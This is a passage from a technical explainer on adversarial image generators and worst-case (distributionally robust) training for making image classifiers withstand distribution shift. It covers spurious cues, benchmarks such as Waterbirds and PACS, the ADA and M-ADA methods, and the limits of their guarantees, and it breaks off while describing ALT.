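# Adversarial image generators for training classifiers to withstand distribution shift

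## Why classifiers fail on shifted images, and what a generator could add

An adversarial image generator is a model that alters training images, or makes new ones of a given class, to increase an image classifier's error. Researchers then train the classifier on those images, hoping to make it more accurate on pictures unlike its original training data. The method is meant to address distribution shift, a difference between the images a classifier is trained on and those it is used on. For example, a wildlife classifier trained on photographs from one set of automatic cameras is often much less accurate on photographs from cameras elsewhere, where the vegetation and light differ. The generators of the early 2020s were small networks that changed colours and textures. By 2026, researchers were steering large text-to-image models for the same purpose.

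### How a background becomes a cue

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image $x$ and outputs a probability $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each class $y$ on a fixed list, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. Cross-entropy loss measures how wrong it is on one labelled image: the loss is $-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the correct class $y$. Giving the right class a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and giving it 0.01 costs about 4.6, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training images:

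$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

ERM relies on the average loss over enough samples approaching the true average. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that this requires the training images and later images to come from the same distribution. If they don't, a low training loss guarantees little about the loss on later images.

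The standard example of this failure is a classifier that misses cows when they aren't on grass. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, report the labels a commercial image-tagging service gave three photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. For a third picture, also by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, give the usual explanation: most photographs of cows show green pasture, so a grassy texture is the simplest signal that predicts the label. Researchers call such a signal a spurious cue, or a shortcut, and this one works only when the cows are on grass.

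Beery and colleagues also measured the problem, using 20 camera traps (cameras triggered by heat or motion) in the American Southwest. Their classifier mislabelled 19.06% of new photographs from locations it had trained on and 41.04% of those from locations it had never seen. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. This may be because a crop keeps the light, the camera angle and a little of the background.

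Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built a controlled version, the Waterbirds dataset, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land, and the classifier had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a rule using only the background would be right 95% of the time. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. After ERM training, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%.

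In their second run, Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting every training image. Average test accuracy barely moved, to 95.7%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 21.3%. Even on the training images, the worst group reached only 35.7%. Once the network could no longer memorise the exceptions, the easiest way to reach a low average loss was to sacrifice accuracy on them.

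### New features and broken correlations

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes between training and testing ($P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X)$), but the relationship between image and label does not ($P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X)$). Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learned to recognize dogs from photographs taken on grass and is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the correct label is still "dog".

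Waterbirds poses a different difficulty. Water, land and both kinds of bird all occur in training, but the test set pairs them in different proportions, with half of each kind of bird on each background. The whole image still determines the label here too, since it shows the bird, but the background no longer predicts the label.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put numbers on the distinction. They assume that some features of an image determine its label and others do not; an aeroplane is an aeroplane whatever its colour and whether or not it is flying. Let $z$ be a feature of the irrelevant sort, with density $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ in testing. Features that occur in only one of the two sets form $\mathcal{S}$ and produce "diversity shift". Features that occur in both, but predict the label differently, form $\mathcal{T}$ and produce "correlation shift":

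$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both run from 0 to 1. In a simplified version of Waterbirds with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, suppose that 95% of the birds on water backgrounds in training are waterbirds and 95% of those on land are landbirds, while in testing both figures are 50%. Diversity shift is then zero and correlation shift is 0.45. A classifier trained on photographs and tested on pencil sketches faces diversity shift instead, because the sketches have features that its training set never contained. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) therefore treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

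The designer of a generator has to know which of the two kinds of shift is the problem. The generator can prepare a classifier for a broken correlation by recombining what the training set already contains, such as a gull and a forest, but to prepare it for sketches, the generator has to supply something the training set lacks. Ye and colleagues found that most training methods of the time beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds of shift.

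### The kinds of generator

A conditional generator is a model that produces an image from a label, a text prompt or another image, plus some adjustable controls. The controls may be a list of random numbers, the numbers that encode a prompt, or the generator's weights.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts the generator to raise that estimate for its own images. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest over realism, whereas an adversarial generator for distribution shift is trained against the classifier.

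A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image, with some randomness, into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple known distribution, so one can draw a new code from that distribution, or change an existing one slightly, and decode it into a new image.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Engineers add varying amounts of noise to training images and train a network to predict what they added. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. In text-to-image systems, a prompt guides every step.

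A generator trained only on the classifier's own training set can inherit the correlation it is supposed to break. Sauer and Geiger point out, for example, that a VAE cannot draw a green zero if every zero in its training data is red. The new variation has to come from somewhere else, such as a design that draws object and background separately, or a model that has already trained on far more images.

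### Random edits and steered ones

Researchers were editing training images long before they had good generators, and simple edits remain the baseline that a generator has to beat. Colour jitter randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation. AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced, is more elaborate:

1. Apply between one and three random operations, such as rotation or posterising (cutting the number of colour levels), in a chain.
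2. Do this three times from the same original, and average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend that average with the original, again with a random weight, so that the picture does not drift too far from a plausible one.
4. Train on the original with its label, and add a penalty, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, that grows as the classifier's probabilities for the original and two AugMix versions move apart.

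In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) disrupt texture by passing an image through a small filter with new random weights each time. Each output pixel is a weighted sum of the colour values in a small square of the input, between one and seven pixels wide in their main experiments. A one-pixel filter recolours the image at random. A wider filter also scrambles any texture finer than the filter, but larger shapes remain because patches that looked alike before filtering still look alike afterwards. A variant blends the result with the original, as AugMix does.

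These recipes take little compute, and their designers need to know only which edits preserve the label. But the edits don't adapt to the classifier's errors, whereas those made by adversarial loss maximisation do. This method computes the classifier's loss on a generated image of a cow, calculates how the loss would change with each of the generator's controls, and adjusts the controls to raise it. The classifier then takes a training step on the new image, still labelled "cow", and the process repeats. If the classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, the search should produce cows without grass, even though nobody had identified grass as the problem.

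A generator steered to make a classifier miss a cow can do so by erasing the cow, so these methods depend on label preservation, the requirement that a generated image still shows the class on its label. The search also takes computing time, which Xu and colleagues count against adversarial methods. And a steered generator may help only because it adds variety. Testing this requires a no-feedback control, in which the same generator runs without the classifier's loss.

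### Keeping the label

Much of the literature on out-of-distribution (OOD) images is instead about OOD detection, where an image belongs to none of the classifier's classes and the classifier should be unsure of it. In an example from Tamang and colleagues, a classifier trained on dogs and cats should not confidently label a fox as a dog.

Generators are also used to train classifiers to detect out-of-distribution images, which is easy to confuse with training them to withstand shift. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, train a GAN to produce images at the edge of the training distribution. On those images, the classifier's loss is the distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between its output and a uniform distribution, which is lowest when every class gets the same probability. The generator minimises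 the same term, so it is adversarial only to the discriminator, which keeps the images close to real ones.

In training for distribution shift, an OOD image shows a known class under conditions missing from training. The cow on the beach is still labeled "cow", and its loss is the ordinary $-\log P_\theta(\text{cow} \mid x)$. Lee and colleagues' recipe would wrongly train the classifier to be less confident that the animal is a cow.

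### The test sets

A source domain is a set of images that a classifier trains on, and a target domain is an unseen set used only for testing. Many benchmarks offer several source domains. In the stricter setting of single-source domain generalisation, the classifier trains on one domain and has to work on several others. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, group image sets by what changes, such as style, background, location or corruption, and note that most sets cover only one kind of shift.

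The smallest test uses images of digits. Xu and colleagues follow a common protocol, training on 10,000 images from MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, and testing on four other sets. MNIST-M lays MNIST digits over patches of colour photographs, SYNTH contains digits rendered from fonts, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers taken from the street, and USPS contains scans of handwritten digits from American mail.

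In *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017), Li, Yang and colleagues assembled PACS (photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch) because they found that photo-only benchmarks such as VLCS had become too easy for deep networks. The PACS domains differ in size, with 3,929 sketches and only 1,670 photographs according to *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024). *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) introduced Office-Home, which has a similar design but many more classes. VLCS combines four existing photo collections that differ in how people chose and framed the pictures. According to *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* (2021), the Caltech images centre on one object, while the other three collections show whole scenes.

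The iWildCam dataset is part of WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built from shifts that practitioners encounter. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) reports about 130,000 training photographs from 243 camera traps, with test photographs from 48 others. The usual score is macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each species, then averages across species so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

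| Test set | Contents | What changes | Origin of the shift | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sets | 5 sets, 10 classes | Colour, background, writing or typeface | Scripted for MNIST-M and SYNTH; collected for SVHN and USPS | Xu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10,000 test photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, at 5 strengths | Scripted | Hendrycks and colleagues |
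| Waterbirds | 4,795 training images, 2 classes | Pairing of bird and background | Scripted | Sagawa and colleagues |
| PACS | 9,991 images, 7 classes | Photo, painting, cartoon, sketch | Artistic style | Li and colleagues |
| Office-Home | About 15,500 images, 65 classes | Art, clip art, product pictures, ordinary photographs | Mostly artistic style | *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* |
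| VLCS | 10,729 photographs, 5 classes | Choice and framing of pictures | Collection habits | *Understanding Domain Generalization* |
| iWildCam | 203,029 photographs, 182 species, 323 cameras | Place, light, camera angle, mix of animals | Arises in the field | Koh and colleagues |

A shift is synthetic if a generator or a scripted edit produces it, and real if it is found in images collected under other conditions. PACS counts as real because people drew its sketches and cartoons, but a classifier for wildlife-camera photos is unlikely to encounter such images. A gain on iWildCam is better evidence of practical use than a gain on PACS or CIFAR-10-C. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to one sort of shift need not transfer to another, and cite a method that improved performance on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

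## The worst-case training objective and what it promises

Adversarial generators for distribution shift grew out of a method that had no generator. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, changed the pixels of training images directly, in whatever direction raised the classifier's loss, and trained the classifier on the results. Later papers call the method ADA. Volpi and colleagues had one source domain and no images from any target domain, so they could not aim at a particular shift. They looked instead for the classifier with the lowest loss on the worst distribution within some distance $\rho$ of the source distribution $P_0$:

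$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $D$ is a distance between distributions, and "sup" means the highest value the average loss can reach or approach. When $\rho = 0$, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

Problems of this form belong to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which chooses a decision by considering every distribution in a set, called the ambiguity set, instead of a single estimated distribution. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) dates the field to Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must decide how many papers to stock without knowing the distribution of demand. In ADA, the ambiguity set is a ball of radius $\rho$ around the training data.

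### What counts as a small shift

The choice of $D$ determines which shifts the classifier prepares for. Some measures of distance only allow the adversary to give existing training images more or less weight, and no reweighting of photographs produces a sketch. Volpi and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it also covers images that never occur in training. It treats a distribution as a pile of earth and asks for the cheapest way to move one pile into the shape of another. The cost of moving one labelled image to another is:

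$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2^2 \;+\; \infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}$$

The function $g$ returns the image's features, meaning the numbers in the classifier's last hidden layer. The distance between two distributions is the average cost under the cheapest plan $M$ for moving one onto the other:

$$D_\theta(P,P_0) = \inf_{M\in\Pi(P,P_0)} \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big]$$

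Measuring the cost in features instead of pixels allows large visible changes. Colouring a grey digit changes many pixel values, but it should barely change the features if the network has learned to recognise shapes. When Volpi and colleagues compared the two costs on digits, the feature cost gave better accuracy on unseen domains.

Measuring distance in the classifier's feature space has a drawback, because the features come from the classifier that needs fixing. If a network relies on grass to recognise cows, swapping the grass for sand changes its features a lot, so a harmless edit counts as a large move under the formula.

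The infinite term forbids any plan that changes the label attached to an image, but the image itself may change so much that it no longer shows that class. Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021) use the same cost in a later method, described in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source*. They openly assume that the label stays correct if each step is small enough, and do not check whether it does.

### From a search over distributions to a search for each image

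Nobody can search through every distribution in the ball. Volpi and colleagues therefore replaced the hard limit $\rho$ with a price $\gamma$ per unit of distance:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))] - \gamma\, D_\theta(P,P_0)\Big\}$$

This version splits into a separate problem for each training image $(x_0,y_0)$. A plan can move each image independently, and both the loss and the cost are averages over the plan, so the worst distribution simply sends every image to its own worst place. The inner value equals the average over $P_0$ of a "robust surrogate" loss:

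$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_0,y_0)) = \sup_{x}\Big\{\ell(\theta;(x,y_0)) - \gamma\, c_\theta\big((x,y_0),(x_0,y_0)\big)\Big\}$$

A high $\gamma$ keeps the altered images close to the originals and a low one lets them travel. What the designer loses is direct control of $\rho$. Still, any $\gamma$ gives a valid ceiling. For every distribution $P$ within distance $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell]-\gamma D_\theta(P,P_0)\big) \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma].$$

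The first step holds because $D_\theta(P,P_0)\le\rho$, and the second because $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma]$ is the highest value the bracketed expression can take. The bound is loose for most values of $\gamma$ but exact for the best one.

The penalised form comes from *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), which deliberately drops the prescribed $\rho$. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, the inner problem has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. But a large $\gamma$ protects only against small shifts.

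ADA alternates between training the classifier and altering images:

1. Start with the original dataset of $n$ labelled images and a classifier with initial weights $\theta$.
2. Take $T_{\min}$ ordinary training steps. Each one draws an image and its label at random and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss.
3. Draw $n$ images from the dataset and copy them.
4. Adjust the pixels of each copy $T_{\max}$ times. Each adjustment follows the gradient of the loss minus $\gamma$ times the cost, with the cost measured from the image as it was in step 3.
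5. Add the altered copies to the dataset under their old labels.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for $K$ rounds in all, then train on the whole enlarged dataset.

For digits, Volpi and colleagues used 100 training steps and 15 pixel adjustments per round, with up to four rounds. From the second round on, step 3 can pick images that an earlier round already altered, so the changes can add up to more than a single round would allow.

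### Replacing free pixels with a generator's controls

A 32 by 32 pixel digit image with three colour channels has 3,072 values that the search can adjust, and the objective doesn't require the result to look like a real photo. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019) searches a set of image transformations instead of adjusting pixels freely. It uses standard search algorithms to find the transformations that the current classifier handles worst, then adds them to the training procedure.

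A conditional generator $G$ takes this further. In place of $x$, the adversary now adjusts the generator's controls $\omega$:

$$\min_\theta \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big] + \mu \max_{\omega\in\Omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\ell(\theta;(G_\omega(x,y),\,y)) - \gamma\,R(G_\omega(x,y);\,x,y)\big] \Big\}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on real images. In the second, $\Omega$ is the permitted range of the controls, $R$ penalizes departures from the original image or its class, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the generated images. A generator that takes only a label ignores $x$. If the generator also takes random numbers, the objective includes an average over them. Some methods use one $\omega$ for a whole batch, while others find a separate one for each image. ADA's search corresponds to letting $\omega$ be the pixels and setting $R = c_\theta$.

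The ambiguity set is now the collection of distributions that $G$ can produce with controls in $\Omega$. The choice of generator therefore determines which shifts the classifier is trained against. If $G$ can only recolour images, searching $\Omega$ for longer will not produce new backgrounds.

### What a weak penalty does

The effect of $\gamma$ is easiest to see with a single feature. Let $z$ be a signed score for the true class in a two-class problem, so that the classifier is right when $z$ is positive and wrong when it is negative. The probability it gives the true class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. Take an image that starts at $z=2$, where the classifier is 88% sure of the right answer. The adversary maximises

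$$h(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}) - \frac{\gamma}{2}(z-2)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition that is easy to solve numerically:

$$z = 2 - \frac{1}{\gamma\,(1+e^{z})}$$

| Penalty weight $\gamma$ | Altered score $z$ | Probability of the true class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 1.27 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
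| 0.1 | −8.00 | 0.0003 | 8.00 |

When $\gamma$ is between 0.3 and 0.5, the adversary produces a slightly harder example. At 0.1 it moves the example ten units, far into the other class, because the extra loss of almost 8 exceeds the penalty of 5. The change is abrupt. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.26 to 0.24 moves the score from about 0.84 to −1.21.

The reason is that the curvature of the loss never exceeds 1/4. When $\gamma$ is above 1/4, the penalty curves down more sharply than the loss can curve up, so $h$ has a single peak. Below 1/4, a single peak is not guaranteed. Volpi and colleagues need the same condition, with the corresponding limit for a real network, to prove that ADA's altered features are close to those produced by a regularised Newton step, a standard optimisation step. In the example, their formula gives 1.70 at $\gamma=0.5$, which is almost exact. At $\gamma=0.1$ it gives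 about 26, which is on the wrong side of the starting point.

The formula keeps the original label at $z=-8$ and gives the same loss whether or not that label is still correct. The image may still show its class, in which case the classifier has a serious blind spot and should be trained on this example. But the adversary may instead have turned a 3 into an 8, and then training on it as a 3 will teach the classifier something false.

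### Digits and street scenes

In their main experiment, Volpi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on the four other digit sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The middle columns use $\gamma=1$, and the last column shows the lowest and highest averages after four rounds as $\gamma$ varied from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{4}$.

| Test set | ERM | ADA, one round | ADA, four rounds | Four rounds, all values of $\gamma$ |
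|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 30.4–34.6 |
| MNIST-M (digits on photo patches) | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.4 | 56.7–60.1 |
| SYNTH (digits from fonts) | 40.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 | 41.8–45.0 |
| USPS (scanned handwriting) | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 76.3–78.4 |

ADA helped on the three sets that look least like MNIST, although most of the gain came only after several rounds. Performance on house numbers remained poor, with only a third classified correctly. On USPS, which closely resembles MNIST, accuracy fell at every setting of $\gamma$. Volpi and colleagues explain that a search for the worst case does not explore domains so close to the source. The loss is small, but it means that worst-case training can reduce accuracy when the real shift is mild.

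The last column is odd given the worked example, because the penalty weight varied by a factor of ten billion and the results barely changed. The most likely explanation is that 15 rounds of pixel adjustment cannot change an image very much, so the number of steps limited the shift and the penalty hardly mattered. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about the objective with its penalty at full strength. Volpi and colleagues also compared ADA with ERM and with standard ways to curb overfitting, but not with random alterations of a similar size. Without that no-feedback control, we can't tell how much of the gain came from searching for hard images and how much from having more varied ones.

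Nobody can tune $\gamma$ properly without target images, so Volpi and colleagues also trained seven classifiers, each with a different $\gamma$, and used the most confident one to classify each test image. This raised accuracy further in several tests, though not on USPS.

The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a set of computer-rendered street scenes. The task was segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes and given as a percentage. Each network trained on 900 images from one place in one condition and was tested on two other places in five conditions: dawn, fog, night, spring and winter.

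The largest gain came from training on a highway at night. The average score rose from 11.7 to 20.5 in a New York-like city and from 14.5 to 23.0 in an old European town. Volpi and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on night scenes becomes strongly biased towards darkness, and that the altered images counteract this. But ADA scored lower than ERM when trained on spring images of the New York-like city, with 13.5 against 15.8 on the highway and 22.2 against 24.6 in the European town.

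These gains also look smaller with a stronger baseline. In *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020) repeated part of the experiment with a network that scored 35.0 after ordinary training on spring highway scenes, where Volpi and colleagues' network had averaged 16.0. ADA added 1.8 points to the stronger network, compared with 7.3 for the weaker one.

### Pushing the images further away

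Qiao and colleagues thought that ADA's images stayed too close to the source. Their own method, M-ADA, adds a term that rewards unfamiliar images. They first train an autoencoder $V$, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on the source domain. It rebuilds familiar images well and strange ones badly, so its error serves as a measure of strangeness. The adversary then maximises

$$\ell(\theta;(x^+,y)) \;-\; \alpha\, c_\theta\big((x^+,y),(x,y)\big) \;+\; \beta\,\|x^+ - V(x^+)\|^2,$$

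where $x^+$ is the altered image. The second term pulls it back in feature space and the third pushes it away in pixel space. In terms of the ambiguity set, the ball has become a ball with a hole: distributions must lie within $\rho$ of the source in features and at least $\eta$ away from it in pixels.

M-ADA also uses meta-learning to change how the classifier learns from the altered images. The classifier takes a trial step on the source images, and the method measures the loss of the resulting weights on each set of altered images. The real update lowers the source loss and these losses together. This is meant to favour steps on familiar images that also help on unfamiliar ones.

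On the same digit task, Qiao and colleagues report average accuracies of 49.3% for ERM, 54.6% for ADA and 59.5% for M-ADA. Removing the term that rewards images for differing from the source lowered M-ADA to 55.4%, and removing the meta-learning lowered it to 58.6%. Removing the feature-space constraint, which is meant to preserve meaning, lowered it only to 58.7%. For these digits, distance from the source mattered much more than this constraint, even though the constraint is central to the theory. More distance did not always help, since accuracy slipped when $\beta$ was very large. Accuracy also fell steadily once there were more than three sets of altered images.

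M-ADA also did well on CIFAR-10-C, scoring 65.6% at the highest level of corruption, compared with 58.3% for ADA and 56.1% for ERM. This result is encouraging for noise and blur, which unconstrained pixel changes can imitate. The gains on SYNTHIA were small, between about 2 and 4 points over ERM.

A recent variant leaves the adversary alone and changes the classifier's learning rate, the size of its training steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, track the Lyapunov exponent of training. This is the average rate at which a tiny change to the weights grows or shrinks over successive steps:

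$$\text{LE} = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\|\delta\theta_t\|}{\|\delta\theta_0\|}$$

A positive exponent means that small differences grow and training is unstable, while a very negative one means that they die out quickly. Zhang and colleagues aim for an exponent slightly below zero. Whenever it rises by $\Delta\text{LE}$, they multiply the learning rate by $e^{-\beta\,\Delta\text{LE}}$, where $\beta$ is here a sensitivity setting, so that training stays near that value.

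Combined with ADA, this raised average accuracy on Office-Home from 44.8% to 49.9%. On PACS, the average rose from 61.6% to 62.1%, with accuracy rising by 11 points when photographs were the source domain and falling with each of the other three. These results suggest that some of the shortfall in adversarial training comes from how the classifier learns, regardless of the images it receives.

### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

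If the target distribution lies inside the ambiguity set, the loss on the target cannot exceed the worst loss in the set. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives this guarantee as one of the approach's attractions, since the actual loss will usually be lower than the bound. However, a real target is unlikely to lie exactly inside a set of generated distributions.

A short derivation shows what happens when it lies outside. Write $Q$ for the target distribution, $\mathcal{A}$ for the ambiguity set and $\mathcal{R}_P(\theta)$ for the average loss, or risk, under a distribution $P$. Suppose that the loss on any one image lies between 0 and $L_{\max}$. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}(Q,P)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ give to the same set of labelled images. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions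 with nothing in common. With densities $q$ and $p$, for any $P$ in $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\mathcal{R}_Q(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_P(\theta) = \int \ell\,(q-p) \;\le\; L_{\max}\int_{q>p}(q-p) \;=\; L_{\max}\,d_{\text{TV}}(Q,P).$$

The inequality drops the regions where $q$ is smaller than $p$, which can only reduce the total, and charges the maximum loss everywhere else. Since $\mathcal{R}_P$ is at most the worst risk in the set, and since the argument works for whichever $P$ is nearest to the target,

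$$\mathcal{R}_Q(\theta) \;\le\; \sup_{P\in\mathcal{A}}\mathcal{R}_P(\theta) \;+\; L_{\max}\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \inf_{P\in\mathcal{A}} d_{\text{TV}}(Q,P).$$

The number $\kappa$ is the coverage gap. *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a class-by-class version for text-to-image diffusion models, with an extra term for hard images that the search misses.

Suppose that the loss cannot exceed 5 and that training has reduced the worst-case risk to 0.4. If the coverage gap is 0.1, the risk on the target is at most $0.4 + 5\times0.1 = 0.9$. If the gap is 0.9, the bound rises to 4.9, which is almost useless, because a classifier that ignored the image and gave ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3. Making the bound useful would require a different ambiguity set, since further adversarial training could lower it only to 4.5, even if the worst-case risk reached zero.

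In practice the gap is probably large. Total variation doesn't account for how similar images are. If a generator draws sketches that differ slightly from the target's sketches, the two distributions may share no images, and the gap is then 1. A Wasserstein distance does account for similarity, but the bound then needs a limit on how fast the loss can change between neighbouring images, and for deep networks that limit is often too large to be useful. Cross-entropy also has no maximum, so $L_{\max}$ has to come from an assumption or from a floor on the classifier's probabilities. Calculating the gap also requires images from the target domain, which the method is meant to do without. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying the conditions the method needs to work than for certifying a particular classifier.

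Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) calculated worst-case guarantees in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*. They solved the fixed-radius problem by optimising over $\gamma$ as well, and worked directly on feature vectors. One classifier was trained on the cartoons and sketches in PACS with an existing method for aligning several source domains. On art paintings, it had 75.7% accuracy and an average loss of 1.16. Its certified worst-case loss among all distributions at most as far away as the paintings was 11.57, much higher than the 1.95 that would result from assigning equal probabilities to the seven classes.

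Distance also predicted difficulty poorly. In the same study, one classifier's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% on test sets equally far from its training data. A ball extends equally in every direction, but real shifts follow only a few directions.

### When the ambiguity set is too wide

The obvious way to close the coverage gap is to let the adversary produce a wider range of distributions, but this set can become too large. According to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, it should be small enough to exclude pathological distributions, which lead to overly cautious decisions.

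In an extreme case, the worst-case objective gives no preference to classifiers that use the image. Suppose that a generator for ten equally common classes can turn every picture into a blank grey square while keeping its label. Blank squares carry no information about the class, so no classifier can have an average loss below $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ on them, and every classifier's worst-case risk is at least $\ln 10$. A classifier that always gives each class a probability of 10% has a loss of exactly $\ln 10$ on any image, so it is an optimal solution to the worst-case problem even though it is useless for telling the classes apart.

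Less extreme versions matter more in practice, because a generator rarely erases everything. It may blur the strokes that separate a 3 from an 8, or shrink an animal until the background covers it. The classifier then uses part of its capacity to fit images that no camera will produce, or learns to make low-confidence predictions on ordinary ones.

A wide set of distributions can do harm even when every image is real. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied the kind of DRO in which the adversary only reweights training examples. They proved that, for classification, this method produces a classifier that just fits the training distribution, the result it was supposed to improve on. They attribute this to the losses used in classification and to the set containing too wide a variety of distributions. Although the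 set allowed almost any reweighting, it was also too narrow, because it contained no new images.

Mehra and colleagues found the trade-off in their own training method, which adds worst-case feature vectors to the training data. They trained a classifier on digits that were upright or rotated by 15 degrees and tested it on digits rotated by 45 degrees. With the largest radius, the certified loss fell from 3.76 to 1.77, a much better guarantee, but accuracy on the test digits fell from 65.6% to 54.5%. Their search could move a feature vector anywhere, even to points that match no image, so the classifier may have learned partly to withstand shifts that could never occur.

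## Networks that learn new colours and textures for each batch

*Improving Diversity with Adversarially Learned Transformations for Domain Generalization* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ALT (adversarially learned transformations), which searches over the weights of a small network that alters images, rather than changing pixels directly. ALT builds a new network for each batch, the small group of images used in one training step, and discards it afterwards.

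### One adversary per batch

In the general objective, $\omega$ now stands for the weights of an image-to-image network $G_\omega$, which takes a picture and returns another of the same size. It has five convolutional layers, each of which computes weighted sums over 3 by 3 squares of its input and then applies a simple non-linear function. On PACS, ALT works like this:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way for the first 400 of 2,000 batches, with 32 images in each.
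2. For every later batch, give $G$ fresh random weights.
3. Pass the batch through $G$, measure the classifier's loss on the results, and adjust $\omega$ to raise it. Do this ten times.
4. Make another altered version of the batch with a random edit, either AugMix or a random convolution.
5. Take one training step on the classifier, then discard $G$.

A simpler version, with the adversary alone, leaves out step 4. In step 3, the adversary maximises

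$$\max_{\omega}\; \ell\big(\theta;(G_\omega(x),y)\big)-\mathrm{TV}\big(G_\omega(x)\big).$$

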